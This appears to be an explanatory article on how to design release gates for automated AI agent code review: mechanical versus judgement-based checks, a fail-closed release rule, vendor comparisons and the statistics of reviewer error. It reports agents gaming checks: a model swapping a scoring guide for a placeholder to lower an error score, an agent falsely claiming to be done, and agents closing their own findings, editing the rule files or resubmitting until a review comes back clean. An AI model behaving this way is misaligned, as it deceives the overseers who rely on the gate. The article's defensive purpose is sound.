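# Mechanical and judgement-based release conditions in automated review of AI agents' work

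## What a gate in an automated review loop decides

AI agents are language models that can edit files, run commands and act on the results. They now write a good deal of software, and at some companies other agents review what they write. In an automated review loop, one agent produces a change, others look for faults in it, the first repairs what they found, and the cycle repeats. The gate is the step that determines whether the work is released, goes back for repair or goes to a person. Similar loops handle other work, such as the written instructions (prompts) that steer models in contract review. A gate can apply a fixed rule or rely on the judgement of a model or a person, and engineers disagree about which should be final.

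### One pass through the loop

Suppose a team asks an agent to add a password-reset page to a website. This author agent edits four files and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its edits into the shared code. Automated tools check the change first, using the compiler, the tests, and a linter, which scans code for forbidden patterns. Then reviewer agents read the change. Each problem that a tool or a reviewer reports is called a finding. A finding has a location in the code and a severity label, such as critical, high, medium or low, based on the problem's consequences. One reviewer reports that reset links never expire (high severity), and another reports that a variable has a confusing name (low severity).

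The gate reads the record, which holds the test results, the findings and the list of files that reviewers have covered. Because a high-severity finding is still open, it sends the work back. The author agent makes the links expire after an hour, and the tools and reviewers check the new version. Only the confusing name remains, so the gate releases the change. Each pass of review and repair is called a round. An agent and its reviewers could continue indefinitely, so a loop also needs a round cap, the maximum number of rounds before it stops or calls a person.

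Working loops vary a good deal around this pattern. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product with no hand-written code. Codex, the company's coding agent, reviews its own change, requests further reviews from other agents and repeats this "until all agent reviewers are satisfied". People may review a pull request but don't have to, and the agent calls on them only when it needs a judgement. At the internet company Cloudflare, up to seven specialised reviewers check each change for areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinator agent then removes duplicate findings, decides how serious the rest are, and approves or blocks the change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on a loop that rewrites prompts, mostly for legal and commercial document review. After three failed attempts to resolve a given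 kind of rejection, the loop abandons the change and restores the last version known to work.

The idea of a gate dates from 1976, when Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, proposed that each stage of programming at IBM should have exit criteria, conditions that the work must meet before it moves on. Without them, he wrote, a checkpoint is "too negotiable to be useful for process control". A trained moderator ran each inspection, labelled every error major or minor, and checked that the programmers had fixed them all. In *Reviews and inspections*, Fagan later recalled that before then, members of one team could hold quite different views of when a part was finished, and a good deal of rework followed. Build systems later automated part of this with quality gates, which might refuse a change that introduces a new issue of the worst grade. Bhati (2026)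 reports in *Beyond Code Generation* that GitHub now runs security scans on agents' changes before a pull request becomes final. Agents may also work while the moderator is asleep; Lopopolo regularly sees single runs of more than six hours, often overnight.

### Mechanical and judgement-based conditions

Fagan's procedure required the team to inspect all of the material again if the programmers had reworked more than five percent of it. This is a mechanical condition because its result follows from recorded data by a fixed computation. Anyone with the versions from before and after the rework and an agreed way of counting gets the same answer. Below five percent, the moderator could choose to check the repairs alone or call the team back. That choice is a judgement-based condition, which a person or a model settles by weighing considerations that no fixed rule lists.

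Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports both mechanical and judgement-based gates. For a mechanical gate, a Stop hook can run a script whenever the agent tries to finish. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify* describes one that runs the tests and keeps the step from ending until they pass. For a judgement-based gate, the user types a goal, and a small separate model reads the conversation after each turn and gives one of three verdicts, which Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* lists as met, not yet met and impossible.

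The goal check is judgement-based even when the goal is "all tests pass", because the evaluating model runs no commands and opens no files. Its only input is what the working agent has put into the conversation. The round cap is also judgement-based if the user sets it with a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns", because the evaluator decides from the conversation whether the run has reached it.

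### Who chose the labels

A rule such as "no critical or high findings" can be applied as mechanically as Fagan's five percent, but it depends on labels chosen by a reviewer agent. The gate counts the open findings with those labels and releases the code if there are none. Anyone who repeats the count will get the same answer, but a second review may label the findings differently. If the agent had graded the reset links that never expire as medium, the same rule would have released the same code in the first round.

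Psychologists faced this problem long before software engineers did. Grove and Lloyd (2006), in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, credit Paul Meehl with distinguishing how data are gathered from how they are combined. Meehl wanted to know whether a clinician or a formula better predicts, for instance, how a patient will fare. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count a scheme as mechanical if its predictions are "precisely reproducible", even if its input data are impressions.

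One of their cases comes close to a severity rule. In 1941 Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined 30 variables using fixed weights. Some variables were nearly objective, such as the duration of the illness, and others were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" character. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90 percent of the patients who went into remission and 85 percent of those who did not improve. The hospital's psychiatrists, using their own judgement, were right for 52 and 49 percent. So a fixed rule can do well on fairly subjective inputs, at least when the people supplying them have no stake in the score.

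Cloudflare has a rule of this sort alongside its coordinator. Reimann explains in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that the company writes its standards as SHOULD and MUST statements, and a model decides which of them a change violates. The rest of the rule is largely fixed. A change is not approved if it breaks a MUST statement in a standard that the company has promoted to "enforced", though severity still determines whether the reviewer also blocks the merge. The model has flagged close to 230,000 violations and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them, about 7 percent.

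Separating the inputs from the way a gate combines them gives four combinations:

| | Fixed combination | Judged combination |
|---|---|---|
| Measured inputs | A script runs the tests and holds the agent until they pass (Agentic Software Engineering) | A model reads the test output in the conversation and decides whether the goal holds (Anthropic) |
| Judged inputs | A model identifies violations, and breaking an enforced MUST statement withholds approval (Reimann) | A coordinator agent weighs the reviewers' findings and approves or blocks (Cloudflare) |

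The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the table, because data that looks measured can still depend on an agent's cooperation. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes gates in ordinary code that check, among other things, whether each requirement traces to a file and a test. The agents record those links themselves, and the system can only audit afterwards whether they did.

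Judged inputs can be made narrower. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark that scores agents on set tasks, avoids model judges where it can. Where it can't, one of its methods is to ask the model a list of separate yes/no questions and use the fraction of passes as the score. One question is whether an orange, sun-like circle appears in the top-left corner of a game window, which leaves much less room for opinion than whether the game looks right.

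### False passes and false blocks

A false pass releases work that has a serious defect. A false block holds back work that has none.

Wahi describes a false pass in detail. One model rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability, while a second model repeatedly rewrote the first one's instructions. The gate kept whichever version produced ratings closest to those of expert reviewers. In one rewrite, the second model replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. Without a guide, the rating model returned prose with no ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for every missing score. Those 3s were closer to the human average than the old ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the gate promoted the placeholder version. Every component had worked as specified. A gate that fails closed, meaning that it refuses release when evidence is missing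 or unreadable, would have rejected this version because its ratings were missing.

Judgement also produces false passes. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's /goals separates the agent that works* describes an agent that declared itself finished although several pieces of the code had never been compiled, and the mistake took days to surface. False passes are expensive mostly because they are discovered late. Fagan estimated that fixing an error late in a project costs 10 to 100 times as much as fixing it early. That figure comes from IBM in the 1970s, though, and the ratio may be much smaller when an agent can rewrite a module in minutes.

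Lopopolo's team keeps "minimal blocking merge gates", and when a test fails erratically, the team often deals with it in a follow-up run instead of holding the change indefinitely. Agents there produce changes much faster than people can attend to them, so mistakes are easy to correct later and waiting holds up a lot of work. He adds that this would be irresponsible where changes arrive slowly. Cloudflare's engineers complained even about reviews that took a couple of minutes, according to Reimann, and the company has begun moving the standards that a program can check into linters that return results in milliseconds.

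A false block delays good work and can also make it worse, because an author agent treats a wrong finding as something to fix. In one of Wahi's loops, a reference answer was mislabeled, and the optimizing model deleted correct compliance rules to match it.

### Who should have the last word

One side wants the final decision to be reproducible and out of the model's hands. Wahi's version is an ordering rule: a mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval, "never the reverse". Write M(p) for the result of the mechanical checks on a proposed change p and T(p) for the grading model's verdict, each either 0 or 1. The system applies the change only if

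M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1,

that is, only if both approve. It then measures R, the share of training cases that pass, and keeps the change only if R has not fallen. The model can therefore stop a change, but it cannot rescue one that the checks have refused.

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* goes further, claiming that no non-deterministic component can be a trustworthy control for another. That seems too strong as a general claim. People are non-deterministic too, yet in Fagan's inspections of one insurance company's program, people checking other people's work caught 82 percent of all the errors found through six months of use.

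*Agents' Last Exam* gives reasons for deterministic checks that are more convincing because they are more modest. Judge models change between releases, which would silently reorder the agents they score. Loose questions fail to separate nearly correct work from correct work. Anyone who has the saved run can repeat a deterministic check at no cost.

The clinical literature favours fixed rules as well. Of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl compared, 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the clinician, who in most of those 8 had extra information. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formula's average advantage at about 10 percent. But these studies concern predictions about people and firms, and many of the facts involved are fixed, such as how many previous offences a prisoner up for parole in the 1920s had. An author agent,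 by contrast, can keep revising its work until it passes the rule.

Defenders of judgement argue that a fixed rule covers only what its writer thought to list, and that an agent trying to satisfy it may find a way to score well without doing the work (reward hacking). Sarkar's employer, Sonar, sells deterministic gates, but he presents the case for judgement fairly in *Loop engineering without verification is just automation*. He writes that a second agent with its own instructions and a fresh context can check whether a change solves the user's problem, which no automated test encodes. Wahi also accepts part of this argument, and keeps a grading model in the loop because no mechanical check can determine whether a new instruction generalises or merely memorises a training case.

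*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) provides some direct evidence for both sides, having compared an automated checker with a model judge over 90 trials. In 11 trials, the checker found no violation but the judge scored compliance at 5 or lower out of 10. The checker inspected import statements, and according to the paper, the judge had noticed services reaching each other in ways that import statements don't show. In another trial, however, the judge gave a 10 to code in which the checker had found a forbidden import. When 30 trials were rerun with a judge from a different company, the new scores correlated with the original ones at only 0.47 to 0.60.

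Handing the decision to a model doesn't end gaming either. Wahi's optimizing model retains the objections to its earlier drafts, so a retry loop can converge on output that passes the grader instead of output that does the task. Bhati asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it.

In practice both sides use mechanical and judgement-based checks, but they disagree about what to do when the two conflict. Requiring both to approve, as Wahi does, can only reduce false passes and add false blocks on a given piece of work, compared with using either check alone. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, which differs between an internal product that its makers can repair within the hour and a compliance review that clients rely on. Bhati would vary the requirement with the risk. A dangerous change would need independent static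 analysis, tests, a review by the code's owners and a trial release, while an edit to the documentation would need far less.

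## How to write a release rule that a machine can evaluate

Vaughan's *The Automated Review-Fix Loop* uses a simple release rule that fits in one line of a prompt. An agent writes a feature, sends it to a reviewer, fixes the findings, and repeats until no critical or high findings remain. A program could check that condition, but the condition would also be met if the reviewer crashed, skipped files or read an old version, or if the agent that wrote the feature closed the findings itself. A more reliable rule needs a clause for each of these failures.

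### Severity levels and limits

Severity levels work best when they are defined by a bug's consequences. Anthropic's *Code Review* documents a service in which several Claude agents review pull requests. Its default levels are Important, Nit and Pre-existing, and Important means a bug that should be fixed before merging. That definition is circular if a gate uses it, because the reviewer has to decide whether the change may merge before picking the label. A team can substitute its own definition in REVIEW.md, a file of instructions for the reviewers. Anthropic's sample file reserves Important for findings that would break behaviour, leak data or block a rollback. Deciding whether a bug would break behaviour still takes judgement, but about the code rather than about whether to merge.

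A priority label can also stop reflecting severity when teams use it to control what the reviewer posts. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* says that Codex posts only P0 and P1 findings there, its two highest priorities. A team that wants to hear about spelling mistakes in its documentation therefore has to raise their priority, and OpenAI suggests the instruction "Treat typos in docs as P1." Another OpenAI sample makes typos P0. This does no harm while the label only controls what gets posted, but if a gate blocks releases on P0 findings, a typo will hold up a release just as a data leak would. It is safer to use separate fields for whether to show a finding and whether it should block the release.

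The rule then needs a limit for each severity level. A reasonable start is no critical findings, no high ones, at most five medium ones and any number of low ones. The limit of five is arbitrary, and a team would have to adjust it. Without a limit on medium findings, a change with 40 of them passes. If the limit were zero at every level, few changes would pass, because a reviewer can nearly always find something else to polish. Anthropic suggests telling reviewers to post no new nits after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't go through seven rounds over style.

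Most published rules count only the problems that a change introduces. Otherwise an agent that fixes one line would be responsible for every old bug in the file. But the reviewer must then decide whether each bug is new, because bugs labelled as pre-existing are not counted.

The count also depends on how the reviewer is set up. Anthropic's sample REVIEW.md caps nits at five per review, so a gate that counted posted nits and allowed five could never fail. Claude Code's `/code-review` command, which reviews changes on a developer's own machine, reports only the most certain findings at low effort and adds less certain ones at high effort. It ignores REVIEW.md, and if the user doesn't type an effort level, it reuses the last one typed, even from an earlier session. OpenAI describes a similar range for its Codex reviewer, from only the most certain breaking bugs to as many findings as possible.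 The rule should therefore specify the reviewer's model, instructions and effort level, and the gate should reject a review that used different ones.

### Review coverage

A rule that checks only for open findings would release a change that nobody has read. The rule therefore also needs a coverage clause, which checks how many of the changed files were reviewed. The list of changed files must not come from the reviewer, who could leave out an unread file and turn 11 of 12 into 11 of 11. A script can take the list from the version-control record before the review starts. Any exclusions, such as generated code, should be written into the rule before anyone sees the change. The script has to rebuild the list for every version because a repair may touch new files.

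OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for teams that run Codex on their own build servers, includes a script that puts a list of the changed files in the reviewer's prompt. But the structured form that Codex fills in has no field for the files it read, so a gate cannot compute coverage from it. A gate also cannot compute coverage from Claude's machine-readable summary, which contains only counts of findings.

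Exclusions can also remove something important from review. Anthropic's sample REVIEW.md excludes findings on lock files, which record the exact outside packages a program uses. That is sensible for a reviewer, because the files are long and machine-written. But agents may install packages that no person has vetted, so a rule that excludes lock files from review needs a separate dependency scan.

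A release rule also needs to define "reviewed". OpenAI's *Build iterative repair loops with Codex* describes a loop that repairs outdated programming tutorials. Its code gives the reviewing model at most the first 7,000 characters of a tutorial and marks the rest as truncated. This may not matter for the samples, which have only five cells each, but the loop would record a long file as reviewed even though the model had seen only part of it. The gate should count a file as reviewed only if the log shows that the whole file reached the reviewer.

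### Tests and scans

The rule should name the tests and scans that must pass, and that list should be kept outside the change under review. Otherwise, "all checks passed" is true even when no checks ran or when the author agent deleted the tests that failed. Anthropic advises users who set goals in Claude Code to name the command and the result that proves success, such as "`npm test` exits 0", and to add any constraints, such as leaving other test files unmodified. A gate can check the result from the command's exit code and the constraint from the list of changed files.

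Reviewers are still needed alongside tests. In *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, Srikanth (2026) describes a tidy-up that renames a notification from `rawResponseItem/completed` to `rawResponseItem/done`. The code compiles, but other programs that listen for the old name stop receiving it. His remedy is a short rule in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for agents working in the repository. In OpenAI's own evaluation, reviewers with such rules made 98 percent of the findings that the rules called for, compared with 58.3 percent for the baseline. This supports writing conventions down, though some would be hard to guess from the code alone. Srikanth leaves formatting and other mechanical checks to continuous integration (CI), the automated build that runs on every change, and keeps them out of AGENTS.md.

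### Evidence tied to one version

Git, the version-control system that GitHub uses, identifies every saved version, or commit, by a hash computed from its contents. The gate should accept a review report only if the report includes the hash of the version awaiting release. Otherwise an agent can get a clean review and then add changes that nobody has reviewed.

This can happen without any intent to cheat. A Claude review takes 20 minutes on average, and Anthropic warns that if someone pushes new code during that time, some findings may refer to lines that no longer exist. If a team has set the service to review each pull request only when it opens, later pushes get no review unless someone requests one. Anthropic's instructions for reading the result do start from a particular commit, so a script that looks up the newest commit won't pick up an older review by mistake. OpenAI's GitHub workflow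 cancels a review in progress when new code arrives and starts a new one. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) pins the source files before the scanners run.

OpenAI's tutorial-repair loop is less strict about this. The repairing model edits a copy and reports its path, and the validation step checks whatever file is at that path. If the model reported the wrong path, the loop would validate the wrong file. A gate should locate the file and compute its hash itself.

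Reviewing every version costs money. Anthropic puts the average Claude review at $15 to $25, so three rounds would cost $45 to $75. GitLab (2026) charges a flat $0.25 for each automated review, though the two services may not be equally thorough. A gate could save money by tying each review to a file and repeating it only when that file changes, but it would then miss cases where a repair in one file breaks another.

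### Missing, late and unreadable reports

The gate should fail closed, but many tools do the opposite by default. In Claude Code, a Stop hook script can keep the agent from finishing by exiting with code 2. According to Anthropic, if a hook script crashes with a different error code and prints no valid decision, the action goes ahead on most events. A hook that calls a web server also lets the action continue if the server fails, unless the user sets `onFailure` to "block".

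A hook can return its decision as JSON. If the user's shell prints a greeting first, Claude Code treats the whole output as plain text and ignores the decision. No error appears, because the script exited normally.

OpenAI's guide to running Codex on build servers handles a missing output file in two ways. In the GitHub version, the steps that publish the review finish successfully even if the file is missing. The job fails if the Codex step reported an error, but a Codex run that ended normally without writing the file would go unnoticed. The GitLab version of the same job stops with an error when the file is missing.

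OpenAI's repair loop is stricter and treats a tutorial as failed if it runs for more than 300 seconds. Unreadable reports should also count as failures. OpenAI's *Automating Code Quality and Security Fixes with Codex CLI in GitLab* checks each report against a fixed schema, so that a change in the model's output isn't mistaken for an empty list of problems.

A gate that fails closed blocks even sound code whenever a reviewer's server is down. The rule can therefore treat missing evidence as a separate outcome from a failed check. The gate still refuses release, but it reruns the check so that the author agent doesn't start repairing sound code.

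### Who may close a finding

The software project Bernstein uses a gate that reads comments from two automated review tools, CodeRabbit and Sourcery. Bernstein's *Review-bot acknowledgement protocol* describes a script that sorts the comments by the tags the tools put in them and marks bugs and security problems as findings that someone must address. The gate blocks the merge until each of these findings is answered, either by a commit whose message cites the finding's number or by a note in the pull request's description with a short reason.

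This prevents anyone from quietly overlooking a finding. But the protocol doesn't restrict who may write the answer, and an author agent can usually write both commit messages and descriptions. A daily job checks the last 30 days of merged work for unresolved findings. It uses the same classifier, so it would catch a missing answer but not a bad one.

Under a stricter clause, the author agent may propose that a finding is closed, a reviewer confirms this on the new version, and only a named person may lower a severity or grant a waiver. The gate also needs a list of findings that carries over from round to round. Otherwise a serious bug disappears from the count when a later review omits it. GitLab's follow-up review rechecks earlier findings and verifies the fixes, and Claude's service resolves a comment thread when a later review shows that the problem is gone.

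A waiver should record the finding, the version, the reason, the person who granted it and an expiry date. A waiver granted for one urgent release can become permanent if it lacks a version or an expiry date.

The gate also has to check that the approver is human. Anthropic points out that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the number a repository requires. It recommends requiring approval from code owners, who are responsible for particular files, and making sure every file has an owner and every owner is human. It also recommends cancelling approvals when new commits arrive, turning off the option to bypass the rules, and keeping the owners' credentials away from agents.

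An agent that cannot waive a finding may get the same result by editing the rule. REVIEW.md is an ordinary file in the repository. In Claude Code, one line in a project's settings file can turn off a user's hooks, although hooks in an organisation's managed settings keep running. The files that define the rule therefore need human owners, and the gate should read them from the main branch because the copy in the proposed change may contain the agent's edits.

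### When the rounds run out

Vaughan describes a loop that stops after five rounds. skills.sh's *Codex Review Cycle*, one developer's add-on, stops after two and lets the user decide whether to continue. Vaughan estimates, without giving data, that five rounds cost three to five times as much as writing the code once and that most of the benefit comes in the first round. Whatever the cap, reaching it should send the work to a person and never count as a pass.

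An agent's turn can end without the release condition being met. Claude Code overrides a Stop hook that has blocked eight times in a row without the agent using a tool in between, and ends the turn with a warning. This is a sensible way out of a stuck loop when someone is at the keyboard, but an unattended script that treats the end of a turn as success would release unfinished work. A model acting as the hook can also report that the condition is impossible to meet, and the agent may then stop.

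The round count should be stored with the change, because a count kept in the agent's session may not last. In Claude Code, for example, a goal's turn count restarts from zero when a user resumes the session. The person who takes over also needs to see what has already happened. OpenAI's repair loop records the findings, edits and remaining problems for each attempt, and such a record would work well here.

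### The complete rule

In pseudocode, the rule is:

```
REQUIRED = tests, security scan, dependency scan, review
LIMIT    = critical: 0, high: 0, medium: 5    (low: no limit)
CAP      = 5 rounds

decide(v, round):          # v is the exact version awaiting release
    scope    = files changed in v, minus exclusions set in advance
    evidence = reports that finished, are readable and carry v's hash
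    open(s)  = findings of severity s that no authorised party
               has closed or waived

    failed     = a required test or scan in evidence failed,
                 or open(s) > LIMIT[s] for some severity s
    incomplete = a required report is not in evidence,
                 or a file in scope has no review in evidence

    if not failed and not incomplete:  release v
    else if round >= CAP:              pass to a person
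    else if failed:                    return to the author agent
    else:                              refuse, and rerun what is missing
```

Suppose that an agent adds a page where customers can download their invoices, and that the change touches 12 files. The required tests and scans pass in every round. The gate receives this record:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version awaiting release | A | C | C |
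| Version reviewed | A | B | C |
| Files reviewed | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Open findings | 1 critical, 2 high | none | 3 medium |
| Decision | Return for repair | Refuse | Release |

In round 1, the critical finding is that any customer can open another customer's invoice by changing a number in the web address. The change is over the limit for critical and high findings, and one file has no review. Either problem alone would prevent release. Because there is something to fix, the gate sends the change back to the author agent, which produces version B.

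The reviewers then read all 12 files in B and confirm the repairs. Meanwhile, the author agent corrects a formatting error and pushes version C. The record at the gate now has no open findings and full coverage, so the shorter rule from Vaughan's prompt would release the change. The full rule discards the review because the review's hash is B's, which leaves the evidence incomplete. The author agent has nothing to repair, so the gate requests only a review of C.

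That review covers all 12 files and reports three medium findings, one of them about a slow database query. The limit is five, so the gate releases C, and the findings stay on the list for later work. If the formatting correction had broken the check on who owns an invoice, round 3 would have been a reviewer's first chance to notice.

As with the password-reset links, the result still depends on the labels, so the gate would release C even if the slow query could take down the whole site on the first of the month.

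### How published rules compare

The most fully mechanical of the published rules comes from Sonar, whose SonarQube product analyses code without running it. Sonar's *Quality gate for agentic AI* lists six conditions, all of which apply only to new code:

- no reliability issues of low severity or higher
- no security issues of low severity or higher
- no maintainability issues of medium severity or higher
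- no dependency risks of low severity or higher
- test coverage of at least 80 percent
- duplicated code of at most 3 percent

These limits are strict, and a program can evaluate all of them. SonarQube's analyser also takes an issue's severity from the rule that the code broke, so no reviewer agent chooses it case by case. However, the gate skips the dependency condition unless the team has a separate subscription. Sonar warns that agents may install packages without anyone checking them, so a team without the subscription loses a protection that Sonar considers important for agents' code. If that team's reviewers also ignore lock files, perhaps nobody checks new packages.

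Teams can copy the gate and change its conditions, and they can mark any gate as qualified for Sonar's "AI Code Assurance" label, so the label doesn't guarantee these six thresholds. The conditions also don't cover whether anyone reviewed the change or who may dismiss an issue. Sonar recommends more than one layer of checking, and its *What is the CI verification loop?* pairs the computed gate with Gitar, an AI reviewer that comments on pull requests.

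Anthropic's review service, by contrast, reports findings and blocks nothing by default. Each review ends with a neutral status on GitHub, even if Claude found serious bugs or the review crashed or timed out. The service doesn't automatically retry failed reviews. If the organisation has reached its monthly spending limit, the service skips the review and leaves a comment.

The last line of the detailed output holds counts that a script can read, such as `{"normal": 2, "nit": 1, "pre_existing": 0}`, where `normal` is the number of findings rated Important. A team could block any change whose `normal` count is above zero, but its script would also have to block changes when the count is missing. Severity, coverage and the closing of findings would still depend on the reviewing agents' judgement. Anthropic advises organisations to require approval by a human code owner and treats gating on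 the counts as optional.

Claude Code has several ways to decide when an agent may finish, and they rely on a model's judgement to different degrees. A Stop hook that runs a script could apply the whole rule above. With a prompt hook, a model makes a yes-or-no decision in a single call. An agent hook, which Anthropic still calls experimental, starts another agent that can read files and run tools for up to 50 turns before deciding. A goal works like a prompt hook and leaves every clause to a model, including whether the tests ran on the current version. Anthropic recommends script hooks over agent hooks for production work. Even a script hook only controls when the agent finishes its turn. An agent with permission to merge could do so before the hook runs, so the release rule also has to apply at the merge.

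On GitHub, Codex completes a form with a priority from 0 to 3, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a location for each finding, along with an overall verdict of "patch is correct" or "patch is incorrect". A guide to Codex hosted by Mintlify describes P0 as a reason to drop everything, P1 as urgent, P2 as something to fix eventually and P3 as nice to have. These definitions cover when to act, but the reviewer has to infer how bad the consequences are.

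The form doesn't tie the verdict to the priorities, so Codex could report a P0 finding and still call the patch correct. The sample scripts post the verdict as a comment and don't fail the build over it. The GitLab version leaves out priorities, so a gate there couldn't count findings by level without changing the form. Srikanth calls Codex an additional reviewer and leaves enforcement to tests, required approvals and branch protection, the settings that block a merge until certain conditions are met.

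GitLab's automated reviewer applies instructions that a team writes once and comments on merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests. Code owners and separate approval rules decide whether a change merges. GitLab describes the review as certifying every merge request, but the reviewer's ability to approve a change or request changes is still only on the company's roadmap. GitLab advises teams to use enforced controls for any requirement that must always hold.

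| Rule | What a program computes | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar's agentic gate | Issue limits, test coverage, duplication | Whether anyone reviewed the change, who may dismiss an issue |
| Anthropic's Code Review | Counts per severity, with no block by default | Severity, what is new, whether a finding is fixed |
| Anthropic's Stop hook with a script | Whatever the script checks | Whatever the script omits |
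| Anthropic's goals | Nothing in the release condition | Every clause, including the turn limit |
| OpenAI's Codex review | The list of changed files and the format of the report | Priority, confidence, the overall verdict |
| GitLab's review flow | Approval rules, separately from the review | The findings and whether a fix worked |

The 12-file change would get a different result under each of these. SonarQube would block it in round 3 if its own analyser had raised the three medium findings, whether they concerned reliability, security or maintainability. Claude's service would not block the merge in any of the three rounds. Adding a script that blocks on Important findings would stop the merge in round 1, and the result in round 2 would depend on whether the script looked for a review of version C or used the latest review. A goal of "no critical or high findings remain" might be met in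 round 2, because the conversation would contain a clean review and the evaluator might miss the later push. On GitHub, Codex would not post the three medium findings if it had labelled them P2.

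## What a passed gate proves, in theory

When a mechanical gate releases a change, the pass proves that the record met the rule, but it gives at most a probability that the change is sound. That probability depends on how often the author agent produces serious defects, how often the reviewers miss them, and what happened before the change passed.

### What one clean review is worth

As an illustration, suppose that 30 percent of an agent's changes have a serious defect, and that the reviewer misses 20 percent of these and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the sound changes. Out of 1,000 changes, 60 of the 300 defective ones and 630 of the 700 sound ones get a clean review. The gate therefore releases 690 changes, and 60 of them, or 8.7 percent, have a serious defect.

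With d for the share of defective changes, m for the miss rate and a for the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(defect | clean review) = dm / (dm + (1 − d)(1 − a)) = 0.06 / 0.69 ≈ 8.7%

That is a real improvement on 30 percent, but it depends as much on the author agent as on the reviewer. If 10 percent of the changes had a defect, the chance of one remaining after the same clean review would be 2.4 percent, and if 60 percent did, it would be 25 percent. A team that moves its gate from routine tickets to hard ones, or switches to a weaker author agent, can't assume that a change that passes is still as unlikely to have a defect.

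The gate also blocks 310 of the 1,000 changes, and 70 of those are sound. Nearly a quarter of the blocks are false.

### Second reviews and shared blind spots

One remedy is to require two clean reviews. If the reviewers are independent, the second also misses 20 percent of the 60 defective changes that got past the first, so 12 remain. Of the sound changes, 567 pass both reviews. The chance that a passed change is defective falls to 12 in 579, or 2.1 percent, but the share of sound changes wrongly blocked rises from 10 to 19 percent.

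Independence here means that the second reviewer is just as likely to miss a defect the first one missed as any other defect. That is a strong assumption for two language models. If the second reviewer instead repeats 80 percent of the first one's misses, 48 of the 60 defective changes get past both, and the chance of a defect after two clean reviews is 7.8 percent. The second review takes as much work as before and blocks as many sound changes, but it lowers the chance of a defect by less than one percentage point.

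Reviewers can repeat each other's misses without copying each other. Suppose three quarters of the defects are obvious, so every reviewer catches them, and each reviewer misses the subtle remaining ones 80 percent of the time. The average miss rate is still 20 percent, but the second reviewer repeats 80 percent of the first one's misses. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, models repeated verdicts this way. Each piece of work has its own chance of acceptance, and the verdicts on it are independent once that chance is fixed. The possibilities range from every call to the reviewer being a fresh draw to every call repeating the first. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly describes the overlap between different models as a factor they all share plus noise specific to each.

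A formula from survey statistics converts the overlap into a number of independent votes. If k reviewers' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent reviewers, which can never exceed 1/φ however large the panel grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models on a language task, which makes the nine worth about 2.2. Using a different company's model may help somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer. But the same study found more overlap between accurate models too, and those are the ones a team would want as reviewers.

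*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that all the members of a panel may respond to the same misleading feature, and looking for disagreement won't reveal that error. For example, if tidy comments make every reviewer lenient, the reviewers will still agree with each other.

A majority vote can even make a pass less informative. In the example with the subtle defects, a majority of nine reviewers would miss almost all of that quarter, because most reviewers miss each of those defects. The panel's miss rate would rise from 20 to 24.5 percent. False alarms would almost disappear, but the chance of a defect in released work would still rise from 8.7 to 9.5 percent. Iyengar shows that majority voting lowers the precision of a pass whenever it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. A team that suffers mostly from false blocks might still find the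 panel worthwhile.

### Asking again until the review is clean

Now suppose that the author agent gets its defective change back, repairs nothing and submits it again. If each review is an independent draw, the chance of at least one clean review in five attempts is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Nearly all sound changes also pass, so 22.4 percent of the released changes would have a serious defect. Without a limit on the number of rounds, every defective change would eventually pass, that share would return to 30 percent, and a pass would prove only that the loop had ended.

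The 67 percent belongs to the independent extreme. If the reviewers always catch the obvious defects, resubmitting those achieves nothing, and the chance falls to the 25 percent of defects that are subtle. Overlapping reviewers give a poor second opinion but hold up better against repeated attempts. Under the two assumptions, the chance that a released change has a defect is:

| What the gate requires | Independent reviews | Reviews that share a blind spot |
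|---|---|---|
| One clean review | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Two clean reviews out of two | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| Five clean reviews out of five | 0.02% | 5.6% |
| Any one clean review in up to five attempts on unrepaired work | 22.4% | 9.7% |

Five clean reviews out of five would also block 41 percent of the sound changes, assuming that false alarms are independent.

Discarding the earlier verdict causes the damage. Out of 1,000 changes, 48 defective and 63 sound ones would be rejected by one independent review and passed by the next with no edit in between, so a change with that history has a 43 percent chance of a defect. The chance is much lower if the author agent repairs its work between reviews. If it removes the defect from three quarters of the 240 defective changes that the first review blocked, and breaks nothing, a clean second review leaves a 5.1 percent chance of a defect. A gate that reads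 only the latest report would treat both cases alike, because the final report looks the same in each.

An agent may also throw its draft away and write a new one. For this case Iyengar derives the chance that the process ends in a correct, accepted draft within N attempts. If p is the chance that a draft is sound, t the chance that the reviewer accepts a sound draft and f the chance that it accepts a defective one, the result is

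S(N) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a = tp and s = a + f(1 − p)

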